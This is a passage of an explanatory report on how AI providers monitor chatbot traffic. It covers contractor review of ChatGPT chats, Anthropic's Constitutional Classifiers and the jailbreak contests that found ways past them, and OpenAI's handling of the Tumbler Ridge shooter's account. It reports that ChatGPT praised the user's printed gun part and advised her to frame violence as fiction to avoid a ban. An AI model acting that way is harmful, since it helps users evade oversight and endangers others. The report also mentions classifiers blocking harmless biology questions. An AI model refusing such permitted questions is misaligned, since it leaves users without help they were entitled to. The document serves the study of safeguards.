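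OpenAI says that the filter is not an anonymisation tool and acknowledges that it can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too much or too little when context is limited, especially in short texts. Even if the filter worked perfectly in all eight categories, it would leave a good deal exposed. National Law Review points out that a sentence without an obvious identifier can still reveal who someone is when read with the text around it. For example, if a user writes that she is the only midwife on her island and is thinking of leaving her husband, the filter could remove every name and number and her neighbours would still know who she was.

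A stricter filter would better protect the user's privacy, but it would also remove details about her job and marriage that a contractor needs to judge whether ChatGPT's advice was good. The memories summary adds more of this background, which gives contractors some of the context that an oracle's operators have but exposes more of her private life.

### Reading other people's questions

Unlike operators who review their own questions to an oracle, a company that reads its customers' questions invades their privacy, and many of those questions are intimate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that young people in particular use ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach. In remarks quoted by Dazed, he argued that such conversations should have the same privacy as those with a therapist, though the law does not yet provide it. In some of the conversations Cox saw, users asked ChatGPT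 to keep the contents secret. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their chats.

The sample that was too small to catch a poisoner would still include messages from many users. If 500 people between them read one message in 8,300, somebody who sends 30 messages a week has about a 17% chance of having at least one read within a year. Because some people write far more than others, the share of users affected would be below 17%, but that would still be tens of millions of people.

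Whether OpenAI properly informed users is in dispute. International Business Times reports that OpenAI did not answer directly when Cox asked if it had ever explicitly disclosed that contractors might read prompts. After the article appeared, the company pointed to a page saying that people may review content to improve the model's performance. Tom's Hardware found that this notice was at least two years old. OpenAI then revised its opt-out instructions, but the new text did not mention human readers.

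*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) bases the objection on European data-protection law. A controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, must inform people before it passes their data to anyone else. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that this duty depends on whether the controller can identify them. On this reading, OpenAI had to tell users about the sharing when it collected their conversations, because it could identify them even if the contractors could not.

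The ruling leaves open whether a sentence on a help page is enough to inform someone. OpenAI can argue that the notice was there all along, and its critics can respond that hardly anybody saw it. Constantin also cites a €15 million fine that Italy's regulator had imposed on OpenAI, including €9 million for processing data without an adequate legal basis. The fine predates the Project Lily report, so it is evidence that European regulators were willing to act against the company, but it says little about whether this project is lawful.

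More readers also mean more places where data can leak. OpenAI finds some contractors through one firm and pays them through another, Mercor. Meta stopped working with Mercor in April 2026 after a data breach unrelated to Project Lily. OpenAI says it logs all access to users' content, limits that access to authorised people who need it, and requires them to have security and privacy training.

Storing every conversation to check for misuse later creates a privacy risk even if no reviewer ever opens them, because others can get access through a court order. During a copyright lawsuit brought by the *New York Times* and others, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats, including deleted ones. VentureBeat reports that the company complied at once but took more than three weeks to tell the users affected. The newspaper also sought access to a large number of conversations to look for people using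 ChatGPT to get round its paywall. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* reports that OpenAI asked the court to reject the demand, while the newspaper said the demand put no user's privacy at risk.

### Whose chats people may read

OpenAI says its staff or contractors may look at a consumer's chats for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support, to deal with legal matters, and to improve its models. Users can refuse only the last, by switching off a setting that is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans. Conversations they had before switching it off remain eligible for review.

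A human may still read the chats of a user who opts out. Çıtak (2025) explains in *OpenAI report reveals it scans chats to stop spies and criminals* that OpenAI continues to monitor all chats for safety. Temporary chats do not appear in a user's history, and OpenAI does not use them to improve its models, but it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety.

Other companies have similar arrangements. Google tells Gemini users that people may review some saved chats. Anthropic told Cox that it reviews chats for model improvement only if users have switched on a setting. But Tom's Hardware says such settings are on by default in every consumer chatbot its writer could think of, so some users who count as having agreed may never have made a choice.

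Business customers get more protection. By default, OpenAI does not use content from its business, education and healthcare plans or its API to improve its models. Classifiers may still scan this material and produce data about it, according to a guide to OpenAI's policies by Usercentrics, which sells privacy software. On the Enterprise plan, OpenAI employees may open a conversation only to resolve an incident, to recover the conversation with the customer's permission, or to comply with the law.

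Because of these defaults, Project Lily's readers sample only consumers who left a setting on. Finding no problems in that sample would be little evidence about hospitals, law firms or people who opted out, a group that might well include someone planning a crime.

### Traffic that nobody may read

Some customers want a guarantee that no person at the provider will see their text. Under a zero-data-retention contract, the provider agrees not to keep a customer's prompts and answers after processing them. A law firm might require such a contract before letting staff paste in a client's documents. Classifiers can still screen each exchange while the model is answering, but no record remains for a person to review afterwards. The pattern-detection scheme that OpenAI has previewed for these customers would restore some of the lost oversight.

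When customers of Microsoft's Azure service opt out of human review, automated checks continue, but nobody looks at the cases the AI reviewer can't classify with confidence. Human reviewers would be most useful in those cases.

A provider can still test how well it monitors traffic it isn't allowed to read. Its staff could open an account on the same terms, send harmful requests and count how many the monitoring flags. This would measure the miss rate without exposing any customer's conversations, but only for the kinds of misuse the staff had thought of. It would not reveal unexpected problems that a person might notice while reading real conversations.

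OpenAI wants to extend this sort of privacy to ordinary users. While resisting the *New York Times*, it announced plans to encrypt messages on the user's device so that nobody else, including OpenAI, could read them. Fully automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small, highly vetted team.

The model has to process a readable version of a message to answer it, so some software must have access to the text somewhere. OpenAI has not explained where the detection would run or what the vetted team would receive. If the team saw only what the detection software sent it, no person could review a random sample of the other messages, and OpenAI would have to find the software's mistakes through planted tests and user reports.

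## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the screening of every exchange

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check every exchange on the models they guard, whereas OpenAI's human reviewers see a tiny share of ChatGPT's traffic. The classifiers screen only for a short list of harms, and the first versions focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers can block a question or cut off an answer midway. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content that Anthropic uses to produce their training data.

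The system is mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that defeat a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, argue that an untrained person would need one to make a weapon, because the work has many steps and a novice can't tell good advice from bad. They illustrate this with a project of 50 steps, each of which succeeds 95% of the time with an unguarded model's help. With the answers that the most successful tester got past the filter, the average success rate per step falls to 77%, and the chance of completing all 50 steps drops from about 8% to about two in a million. This probably exaggerates the protection, since a real person could recover from a failed step by asking again. But the example shows why a filter that lets some answers through may still be worth having.

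### From a written list to a filter

Anthropic has replaced the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, published in early 2025, but it still starts from a constitution written in ordinary language. The constitution for chemical weapons permitted high-school chemistry and explanations of household chemicals, and forbade help with purifying restricted chemicals or scaling up their production. A constitution has to list permitted topics so that the classifier doesn't block harmless questions that sound like forbidden ones.

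A language model then writes questions and answers covering both halves of the list. Anthropic used a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse, since one that refused would produce few examples of harmful answers. Software removed any accidental refusals, then multiplied the remaining examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Contractors supplied extra harmless questions. Because most of the examples are synthetic, Anthropic can respond to a new threat by editing the constitution and retraining the classifiers, without first collecting real cases from customers' conversations.

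The first version had two classifiers, both adapted from language models. The input classifier scored the whole prompt and could block it before Claude answered. The output classifier scored the answer after every token, estimating

*p*(the complete answer will be harmful | the tokens so far).

Once the estimate passed a set threshold, the system stopped the answer. This let users read answers as they appeared, as people expect of a chatbot, but they kept whatever had appeared before the system stopped. In a test of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, Sharma and colleagues found 117 (1.17%) in which the output classifier intervened only after harmful information had appeared.

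### Attacks on the first version

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from about 3,200 to 7,400. No single jailbreak got all ten questions answered with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

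The prototype achieved this by being so strict that it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. The test therefore showed only that an unusably strict filter could resist these attackers. One report at first looked like a complete success, but only because a software error had let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

An improved version, aimed at chemical weapons, refused far less. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post published alongside the paper, gives success rates for 10,000 computer-generated attacks of 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

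Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days, and one of them found a universal jailbreak.

The demonstration was in some ways easier than a real attack. Participants had an automatic grader to tell them whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them. Still, a few hundred members of the public found in a week what the invited testers had not found in two months. The two tests used different questions, so they are not strictly comparable, but they do show that a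 clean result from one group is weak evidence of what the next group will find.

### Judging the question and answer together

Attackers exposed the first design's weaknesses by disguising or splitting up their requests so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful by itself. To address this, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier". It scores the prompt first, then keeps scoring the prompt and answer together while Claude is writing. This made the system harder to break, but it took 50% more computation to run than the older pair.

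To reduce computation, Anthropic's researchers screened traffic in stages. A small classifier checked every exchange and passed suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Many false alarms were acceptable at the first stage because each led to a second check instead of a refusal. In this interim version, about 10% of traffic went to the second stage. The system used less than a fifth of the computation of the single exchange classifier, although much of the reduction came from a newer underlying model and more efficient software.

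The final version uses an activation probe as its first stage. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that turns those numbers into a prediction. At token *t*, it calculates

*p* = σ(*W* · *a* + *b*),

where *a* is the list of activations at that token, from all the layers. Training sets the weights *W* and the constant *b*, and the function σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1.

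The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model already computes. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's open Gemma models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training the probe is hard because each example has just one label for the whole exchange. Two exchanges may share a harmless opening before one of them turns to weapons, and ordinary training would push the probe to score that opening at about 50%. Cunningham and colleagues give most weight in training to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so that it can score the shared opening as harmless. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer.

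When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier adapted from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, examines the exchange too. The system then decides on a weighted sum of the two raw scores:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier).

In tests on recorded attacks, combining a probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone. The probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe and classifier could more often correct each other's mistakes.

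### Tests of the newer versions

Cunningham and colleagues counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got a model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table compares the four designs.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
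| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the lower cost. Anthropic says the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. At that price, a company has little financial reason to leave any traffic unchecked.

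The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from the 0.38% in its 2025 paper to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their own tests, it refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The final version also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. The 0.05% figure comes from a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, which the system scored without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of that traffic to the second stage.

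The evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker. Testers spent about 1,736 hours attacking it and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. If it were no better than the first design, 198,000 attempts should have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The final version is probably better, but one vulnerability is too few to show by how much. Anthropic also changed the reward scheme and half the questions between the earlier and later tests.

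The reward programme's testers found no universal jailbreaks in the interim two-stage version, but experts outside the programme did. Those experts needed automated tools and a lot of effort. A well-equipped attacker might therefore succeed against the final version too.

### An illustrative calculation with two stages

The error rates in this example are invented and do not describe any real system. Suppose a service handles 2.5 billion exchanges a day, about ChatGPT's reported traffic in mid-2025, and one in a million is dangerous. The first stage misses 5% of dangerous exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The second stage examines only the exchanges flagged by the first. It misses 5% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the first stage's.

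| | Dangerous exchanges | Harmless exchanges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All traffic | 2,500 | About 2.5 billion |
| Flagged by the first stage | 2,375 | About 2.5 million |
| Flagged by both stages | 2,256 | About 25,000 |

The company would need about 35,000 people to review the first stage's flags if each flag took five minutes and each person worked six hours a day. The second stage cuts the number of flags to about 27,000 a day, which about 380 people could review. About one in twelve of those flags would be a real case, so the reviewers would have reason to pay attention. About 244 dangerous exchanges would get through each day, 125 past the first stage and 119 past the second.

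The number of exchanges left for human review stays small only if the two stages make different mistakes about harmless traffic. Both might flag a toxicology student's homework as a poisoning plan, for example. If the second stage wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless exchanges it received instead of 1%, the company would need about 3,500 reviewers. If it repeated all of the first stage's false alarms, the company would need the full 35,000.

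If both stages would miss the same exchange, the second stage's failure makes no difference, because an exchange that gets past the first stage never reaches the second. If the second stage had exactly the same blind spots as the first, it would miss none of the 2,375 dangerous exchanges it received, and daily misses would fall from 244 to 125.

The company might run the second classifier overnight as a backup, on everything the first stage had passed. If the two classifiers' errors were independent, the second would find all but about 6 of the 125 missed exchanges, but it would also raise some 25 million false alarms. If it shared the first stage's blind spots, it would find none of the 125. Cunningham and colleagues' finding that probes and classifiers err somewhat differently is encouraging for such a backup, but "less correlated" errors are still far from independent.

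A filter's average miss rate can also be misleading when people are trying to get past it. Someone who finds a wording that works can reuse it, so a filter that stops 95% of attempts in a test may stop almost none of that person's later attempts.

People cannot check each of the real system's decisions at the 0.05% refusal rate Anthropic measured. There would be 1.25 million refusals a day across 2.5 billion exchanges, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 17,000 people. If one exchange in a million were dangerous, at least 499 of every 500 refusals would be of harmless requests.

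### When the traffic changes

Users and attackers keep changing what they ask after a classifier's training ends. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, point out that the resulting decline in the classifier's performance can be hard to notice. New harmful material that the classifier misses is counted as passed traffic, so the number of blocked exchanges stays the same.

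Small probes added to a classifier use its activations to estimate whether each verdict is wrong. One probe checks "safe" verdicts for harmful content the classifier missed, and another checks "unsafe" verdicts for harmless content it blocked. If a verdict is more likely wrong than right, the system reverses it. In tests with three publicly available classifiers and two datasets, the method caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe content the classifiers had missed. A sustained rise in estimated errors also sets off an alarm, without anyone having to label new exchanges.

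Sandoval and Topcu tested the alarm on traffic checked by Llama-Guard-3, a publicly available safety classifier. They left ten categories of harm out of the probes' training, then added them to the traffic one at a time, gradually raising each category's share from zero towards 30%. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the new material made up 11.5% of the traffic. In a separate set of 100 simulated episodes, retraining the probes with a limited number of labelled examples restored the earlier performance 79 times. The other 21 episodes required more examples or retraining of the classifier itself.

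That alarm would work for a sudden surge in a new kind of scam. It would come far too late for weapons questions, which make up 0.0001% of the traffic in the example above and would reach only 0.01% after a hundredfold increase. The added material also came from existing collections, so nobody was adapting their requests to avoid detection.

When harms are rare, a company has to search for the failures. Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular attacks by human testers, because relying on a fixed set of automated tests can produce a classifier that does well only on those tests.

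### Coverage without context

For the harms on its list, this kind of screening covers every exchange, as full human review would, and keeps much of that review's timing. Anthropic now uses it on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, classifiers run on every request and also check files, search results and anything else the model reads. The list includes offensive hacking techniques, much of biology, some work on building advanced AI models, and attempts to copy Fable's abilities. When a classifier blocks a request, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead, so a false alarm often leaves the user with a somewhat worse answer rather than none.

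Coverage also depends on the company keeping the classifiers switched on, however accurate they are. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic left its biological-weapons classifiers off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

A classifier can compare an answer with its question, but it can't check whether the person asking about a virus works in a vaccine laboratory. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and that skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic uses a "safety margin", blocking requests that are probably harmless but close to prohibited ones.

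At Fable 5's launch, the margin covered almost all of biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. Security specialists had similar trouble. According to SC Media, one found that asking for secure code set off the safeguards.

In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution in more detail and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced switches to a weaker model in biology by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it gives no miss rate in the announcement, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change also reduced safety. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the switch. Anthropic does not yet consider Fable suitable for professional biology researchers and plans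 to offer them vetted access.

Named people can answer for the constitution and the threshold, but nobody makes an accountable judgement about a particular student's question.

The system does not screen for harms that nobody has listed, although computing demands are no longer much of an obstacle to a longer list. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 small probes at once on a Gemma model, which kept 97–98% of its normal processing speed. The probes follow short logical rules that a person can read, so staff could explain why a probe flagged an exchange. But the probes averaged only about 80% accuracy across 24 tasks. If one wrongly flagged 20% of harmless exchanges, it would raise 500 million false alarms a day on the traffic in the example. Each probe also needs labelled examples of the harm it is meant to find, so somebody must think of that harm first.

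Anthropic has tried a less restricted check, in which Claude gives a short safety assessment of the conversation after each of its answers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that since June these assessments have revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. On Fable 5, with a 1% false positive rate, they flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Those figures measure agreement between two AI systems, so harms that both missed would not lower them. The assessment also comes too late to stop the user from reading the answer.

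## The Tumbler Ridge case, from automated flag to human decision

Usually nobody looks at the case when a classifier blocks a chemistry question, but when a ChatGPT user appears to be planning violence, OpenAI has people read the conversations and decide whether to tell the police. In June 2025 its staff reviewed the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a Canadian town of about 2,400 people. They closed the account but did not contact the police. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. CP24 (2026) reported that 27 people were injured.

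### From the flag to the ban

The most direct account of the decision is a letter from Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, to Canada's AI minister, dated 16 days after the shooting. O'Leary (2026) writes that an automated system detected the account and that people then reviewed whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account for breaking the rules but did not refer it because, from what they could see at the time, they "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

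The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that about a dozen employees discussed the case. The user had described scenes of gun violence over several days. Some employees saw these descriptions as a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. OpenAI has said it considered contacting the police, according to The Associated Press (2026). O'Leary does not mention any disagreement among the staff.

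The automated system brought the case to people's attention about eight months before the attack. The failure at this stage was in the decision those people made. If OpenAI's staff had read every ChatGPT conversation, they would probably have seen the case only a few days sooner.

They may have applied their rule correctly. An attack eight months away is not imminent, so a rule limited to imminent threats excludes someone who is serious but not yet ready. Nobody has shown that Van Rootselaar had a plan in June 2025. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* cites a magazine report that the ban followed talk of attacking a well-known shopping mall, which was not the place she later attacked.

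### Who made the decision

The people suing OpenAI give a different account of what happened between the review and the ban. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes their claims and the company's reply. No court has yet decided which account is correct.

| Question | OpenAI's account | The plaintiffs' allegation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What did the review find? | No credible and imminent planning | Investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police |
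| Who decided against a referral? | Not Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs | Lehane or someone under him, with Sam Altman's approval |
| Why? | The case did not meet the threshold | Executives feared for the company's public image |

The complaint makes its claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for what their client believes but cannot yet prove. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calls the claim absolutely false and says that the investigators and the legal department report to him. His quoted remarks address Lehane's role and the company's motives, but not whether the investigators recommended a referral.

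Brian Fishman, who runs OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, gave evidence in November 2026 to the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in 2024. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that he said experts in the legal team make these judgement calls. HeadTopics is an aggregator and gets the month of the Tumbler Ridge shooting wrong, so it is a weak source for the details of his evidence.

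People at OpenAI exercised judgement in this case, perhaps a great deal of it, but there was little public accountability because outsiders still do not know whose judgement prevailed. Altman apologised to the town in April 2026, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". He accepted that the outcome was wrong but did not identify who chose it or what they knew.

### The lawsuits

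The parents of a badly wounded girl sued in March 2026. Seven families sued in California in April, and 30 people who had been at the school sued on 2 September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported that David Eby, then premier of British Columbia, blamed OpenAI for the September suits because it had left a mediation process. On 21 September the province and the local school board filed their own complaint, seeking the cost of policing, health care and a new school.

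British Columbia's case starts from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision on a psychotherapist's duty to protect others from a dangerous patient. In *B.C. sues OpenAI*, Parminder Kumar Sharma (2026) notes that no court has applied such a duty to an AI company, and that OpenAI had not answered the substance of any of the Tumbler Ridge claims when the province sued. The company wants to argue them in British Columbia. Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, doubts that the duty extends that far, because a chatbot lacks the "special relationship" that a therapist has with a patient.

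The province also accuses OpenAI of "negligent undertaking", meaning that it publicly took on the job of detecting and referring threats, then did it carelessly. If this claim succeeds, a company that promises to monitor its users and does it badly could face liability it would have avoided by making no promise. Companies might respond by reporting far more people, or by arranging to see less of what users do. The province also alleges "negligent entrustment", meaning that OpenAI supplied ChatGPT again to somebody it had already banned for violent misuse. That claim depends on the second account.

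### The second account

Van Rootselaar opened another ChatGPT account after the ban. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it did not catch her. O'Leary writes that the company found the account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

Having people read more of the conversations could have changed the outcome here if the conversations were alarming, and the evidence that they were has grown stronger since the shooting. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) describes repeated conversations about building and using firearms, and others about explosives, suicide and imagined mass shootings. Some date from September 2025 or later, so they must have been on the shooter's second account if she had only two. In one, she uploaded a photograph of a gun part she had 3D-printed, and ChatGPT complimented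 her on it.

The magazine's reporter says he reviewed material from the chat history and spoke to several sources. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that an earlier article in the same series did not disclose its sources. A court has since given the reports some support. On 3 December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered the release of OpenAI's records of the conversations. According to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the plaintiffs asked her to keep some passages hidden because they contained "tactical advice and operational guidance" about weapons, and she agreed.

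The conversations therefore did include such advice, although the ruling as reported does not specify which account it appeared on. Corley was deciding what the public may see, not whether OpenAI was at fault. She set the release for 8 December, and it should show what was on the second account and when.

If the magazine's description is right, a person who had read the whole account would very probably have raised the alarm. But full human review does not guarantee that any one person would read the whole account. Reading all of ChatGPT's traffic would take millions of people, so one reviewer might see a photograph of a homemade gun part and take the user for a hobbyist, while another might see a violent story weeks later and take her for a writer. Mother Jones also reported that ChatGPT advised her to present violent scenes as fiction to avoid another ban. A reviewer would need both conversations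 and the record of the June ban to see the danger.

OpenAI could have linked the two accounts without reading anyone else's messages. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the province's complaint states that the company held a name, an email address, IP addresses and a rough location for both accounts. If so, software could have compared the new account's details with those of people banned for violence. Some matches would be wrong, because siblings can share an internet connection and strangers can share a name. But staff could check each match before closing an account, and they could accept many false matches for the few users whose cases had come close to a police referral.

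What would have helped depends on whether the second account ever raised a flag, which O'Leary does not say. If its scores fell just short of the threshold, a lower threshold would have brought it to a reviewer. If a reviewer dismissed a flag, knowing about the earlier ban might have changed that decision. If the classifier scored everything as harmless because of the fictional framing, a modest change in the threshold would have done little.

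Even an alarmed reader would have had to persuade whoever decides on referrals, and the police would then have had to prevent the attack. The police might have learned things that OpenAI could not see. The Decoder mentions that Van Rootselaar allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox. It remains unknown whether a police visit would have stopped her.

### What OpenAI changed

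The most important change promised in O'Leary's letter concerns the referral criteria, which now cover a user who may be about to commit an attack but never mentions its target, means and timing. Mental-health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. OpenAI also promised a direct contact point with Canadian police and periodic checks of the thresholds at which its automated systems raise a flag. It promised to improve its detection of banned users who return, giving priority to the most dangerous.

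O'Leary writes that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account today. She also says the work with outside experts began "several months" before her letter, which puts it before the shooting. OpenAI therefore seems to have been loosening its criteria while Van Rootselaar was using her second account. If staff had applied the new criteria to recent bans for violence, they might have referred her in time. O'Leary does not say that anyone did this, or exactly when each change took effect. Reopening the closest cases whenever the criteria change would take little work, since somebody has already read them.

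A contact point with the police speeds up a referral once OpenAI has decided to make one, so it would not have helped in June 2025, when OpenAI decided not to make a referral.

In April 2026 OpenAI described the resulting process, in which a reviewer reads a flagged conversation in context and can then dismiss the case, act on a breach of the rules or escalate it. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The company does not say how often reviewers disagree, or what happens when investigators want a referral and managers do not, as the plaintiffs allege happened in this case.

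The post also does not mention Tumbler Ridge. In *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*, Harrison Dupré criticised it for treating violence by ChatGPT users as hypothetical the day before the seven families' suits became public. She adds that OpenAI's customer service has encouraged banned users to open new accounts, which, if accurate, undermined the company's own bans.

In another case, a woman suing anonymously asked a San Francisco court in April 2026 to order OpenAI to cut off one user and make sure he had not created new accounts (*Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO*, 2026). Such an order would legally require OpenAI to detect the user if he returned, but the company would still need a reliable way to recognise him.

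OpenAI announced further measures in autumn 2026. According to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*, ChatGPT can automatically end a conversation if the user seems fixated on violence or intends serious harm, and OpenAI can temporarily suspend an account after several such endings. TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori* reports that signs of violence in recent conversations can also make ChatGPT more cautious with a question that looks innocent. This would address part of the problem with the second account, where a question about a gun part could look ordinary unless the system considered what came before it.

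### Which decisions can be routine

OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to police over violence in the third quarter of 2026, a little over two a day, or about one case for every six million weekly users. In the first half of the year, it sent the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation, about 700 a day, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. The daily rate of child-safety reports was roughly 300 times that of police referrals over violence.

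Child-safety reports can be routine because the evidence is usually in the file. An abusive image is illegal whatever the uploader intended, and a trained reviewer can generally confirm what it shows without having to predict what the user will do next. OpenAI's reports averaged about one piece of content each. US law requires companies to report such material once they know of it, and the national centre exists partly to receive these reports.

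Better software can safely take over more of this work. Kumari, in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, reports that in OpenAI's early tests a new classifier cut the number of images reviewers would need to check by 48% while finding about as many abusive ones. The figures come from OpenAI's own evaluation, but vetted groups can check them because OpenAI offers them the tool for free.

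A threat of violence is harder to confirm because the crime has not happened. The same paragraph could come from a novelist, a frightened student or a future killer. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, said that current technology cannot reliably tell such people apart (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*). He thinks a credible threat can be recognised only from behaviour over several sessions.

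Software can reasonably end violent conversations and pause accounts automatically, but a person should decide on each police referral. If ChatGPT wrongly ends a novelist's conversation, she loses some time. She can appeal if OpenAI wrongly bans her, but OpenAI cannot undo a police visit.

OpenAI can afford to have people make the final decision. Suppose it considers ten cases for every one it refers, and a dozen people spend two hours on each. For 200 referrals a quarter, this comes to 48,000 hours of work, or about 100 full-time staff. Those numbers are invented, but they suggest that the company does not need to automate the decision to save money. Choosing the right few thousand cases from billions of conversations is harder, and software does that.

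OpenAI also has options between banning an account and calling the police. It can notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's, and in April it planned to let adults name a trusted contact. TecnoAndroid reports that OpenAI may now also tell parents when it suspends a teenager's account over violence. A mistaken message to a parent usually does less damage than a mistaken police report, so OpenAI could notify parents on weaker evidence. But only families who have linked their accounts would get the message, and a parent may also be in danger, like Van Rootselaar's mother, who was among the people she killed.

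### Where to set the referral threshold

People who want OpenAI to report more cases can point to the difference in harm. A needless police visit is frightening and sometimes dangerous, but a school shooting kills children. A simple calculation shows how far this argument could go. Let *p* be the chance that a user will carry out an attack, *e* the chance that a report prevents it, *L* the harm of the attack and *W* the harm of a wrongful report. Reporting does more good than harm when

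*p* × *e* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *W*.

If an attack is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful report and the police stop one in five attacks they hear about, OpenAI should report anyone with more than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of attacking. "Credible and imminent" sounds like a much higher threshold.

At ChatGPT's size, the same rule would lead to many wrongful reports. If one in 100,000 of its 1.2 billion weekly users were just above the 1 in 2,000 level in a given quarter, OpenAI would report 12,000 people. About six of them would be future attackers, and the police would stop one or two. The police would also investigate the other 11,994 because of something they had typed. Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on how much weight one gives to *W*, and people disagree about this.

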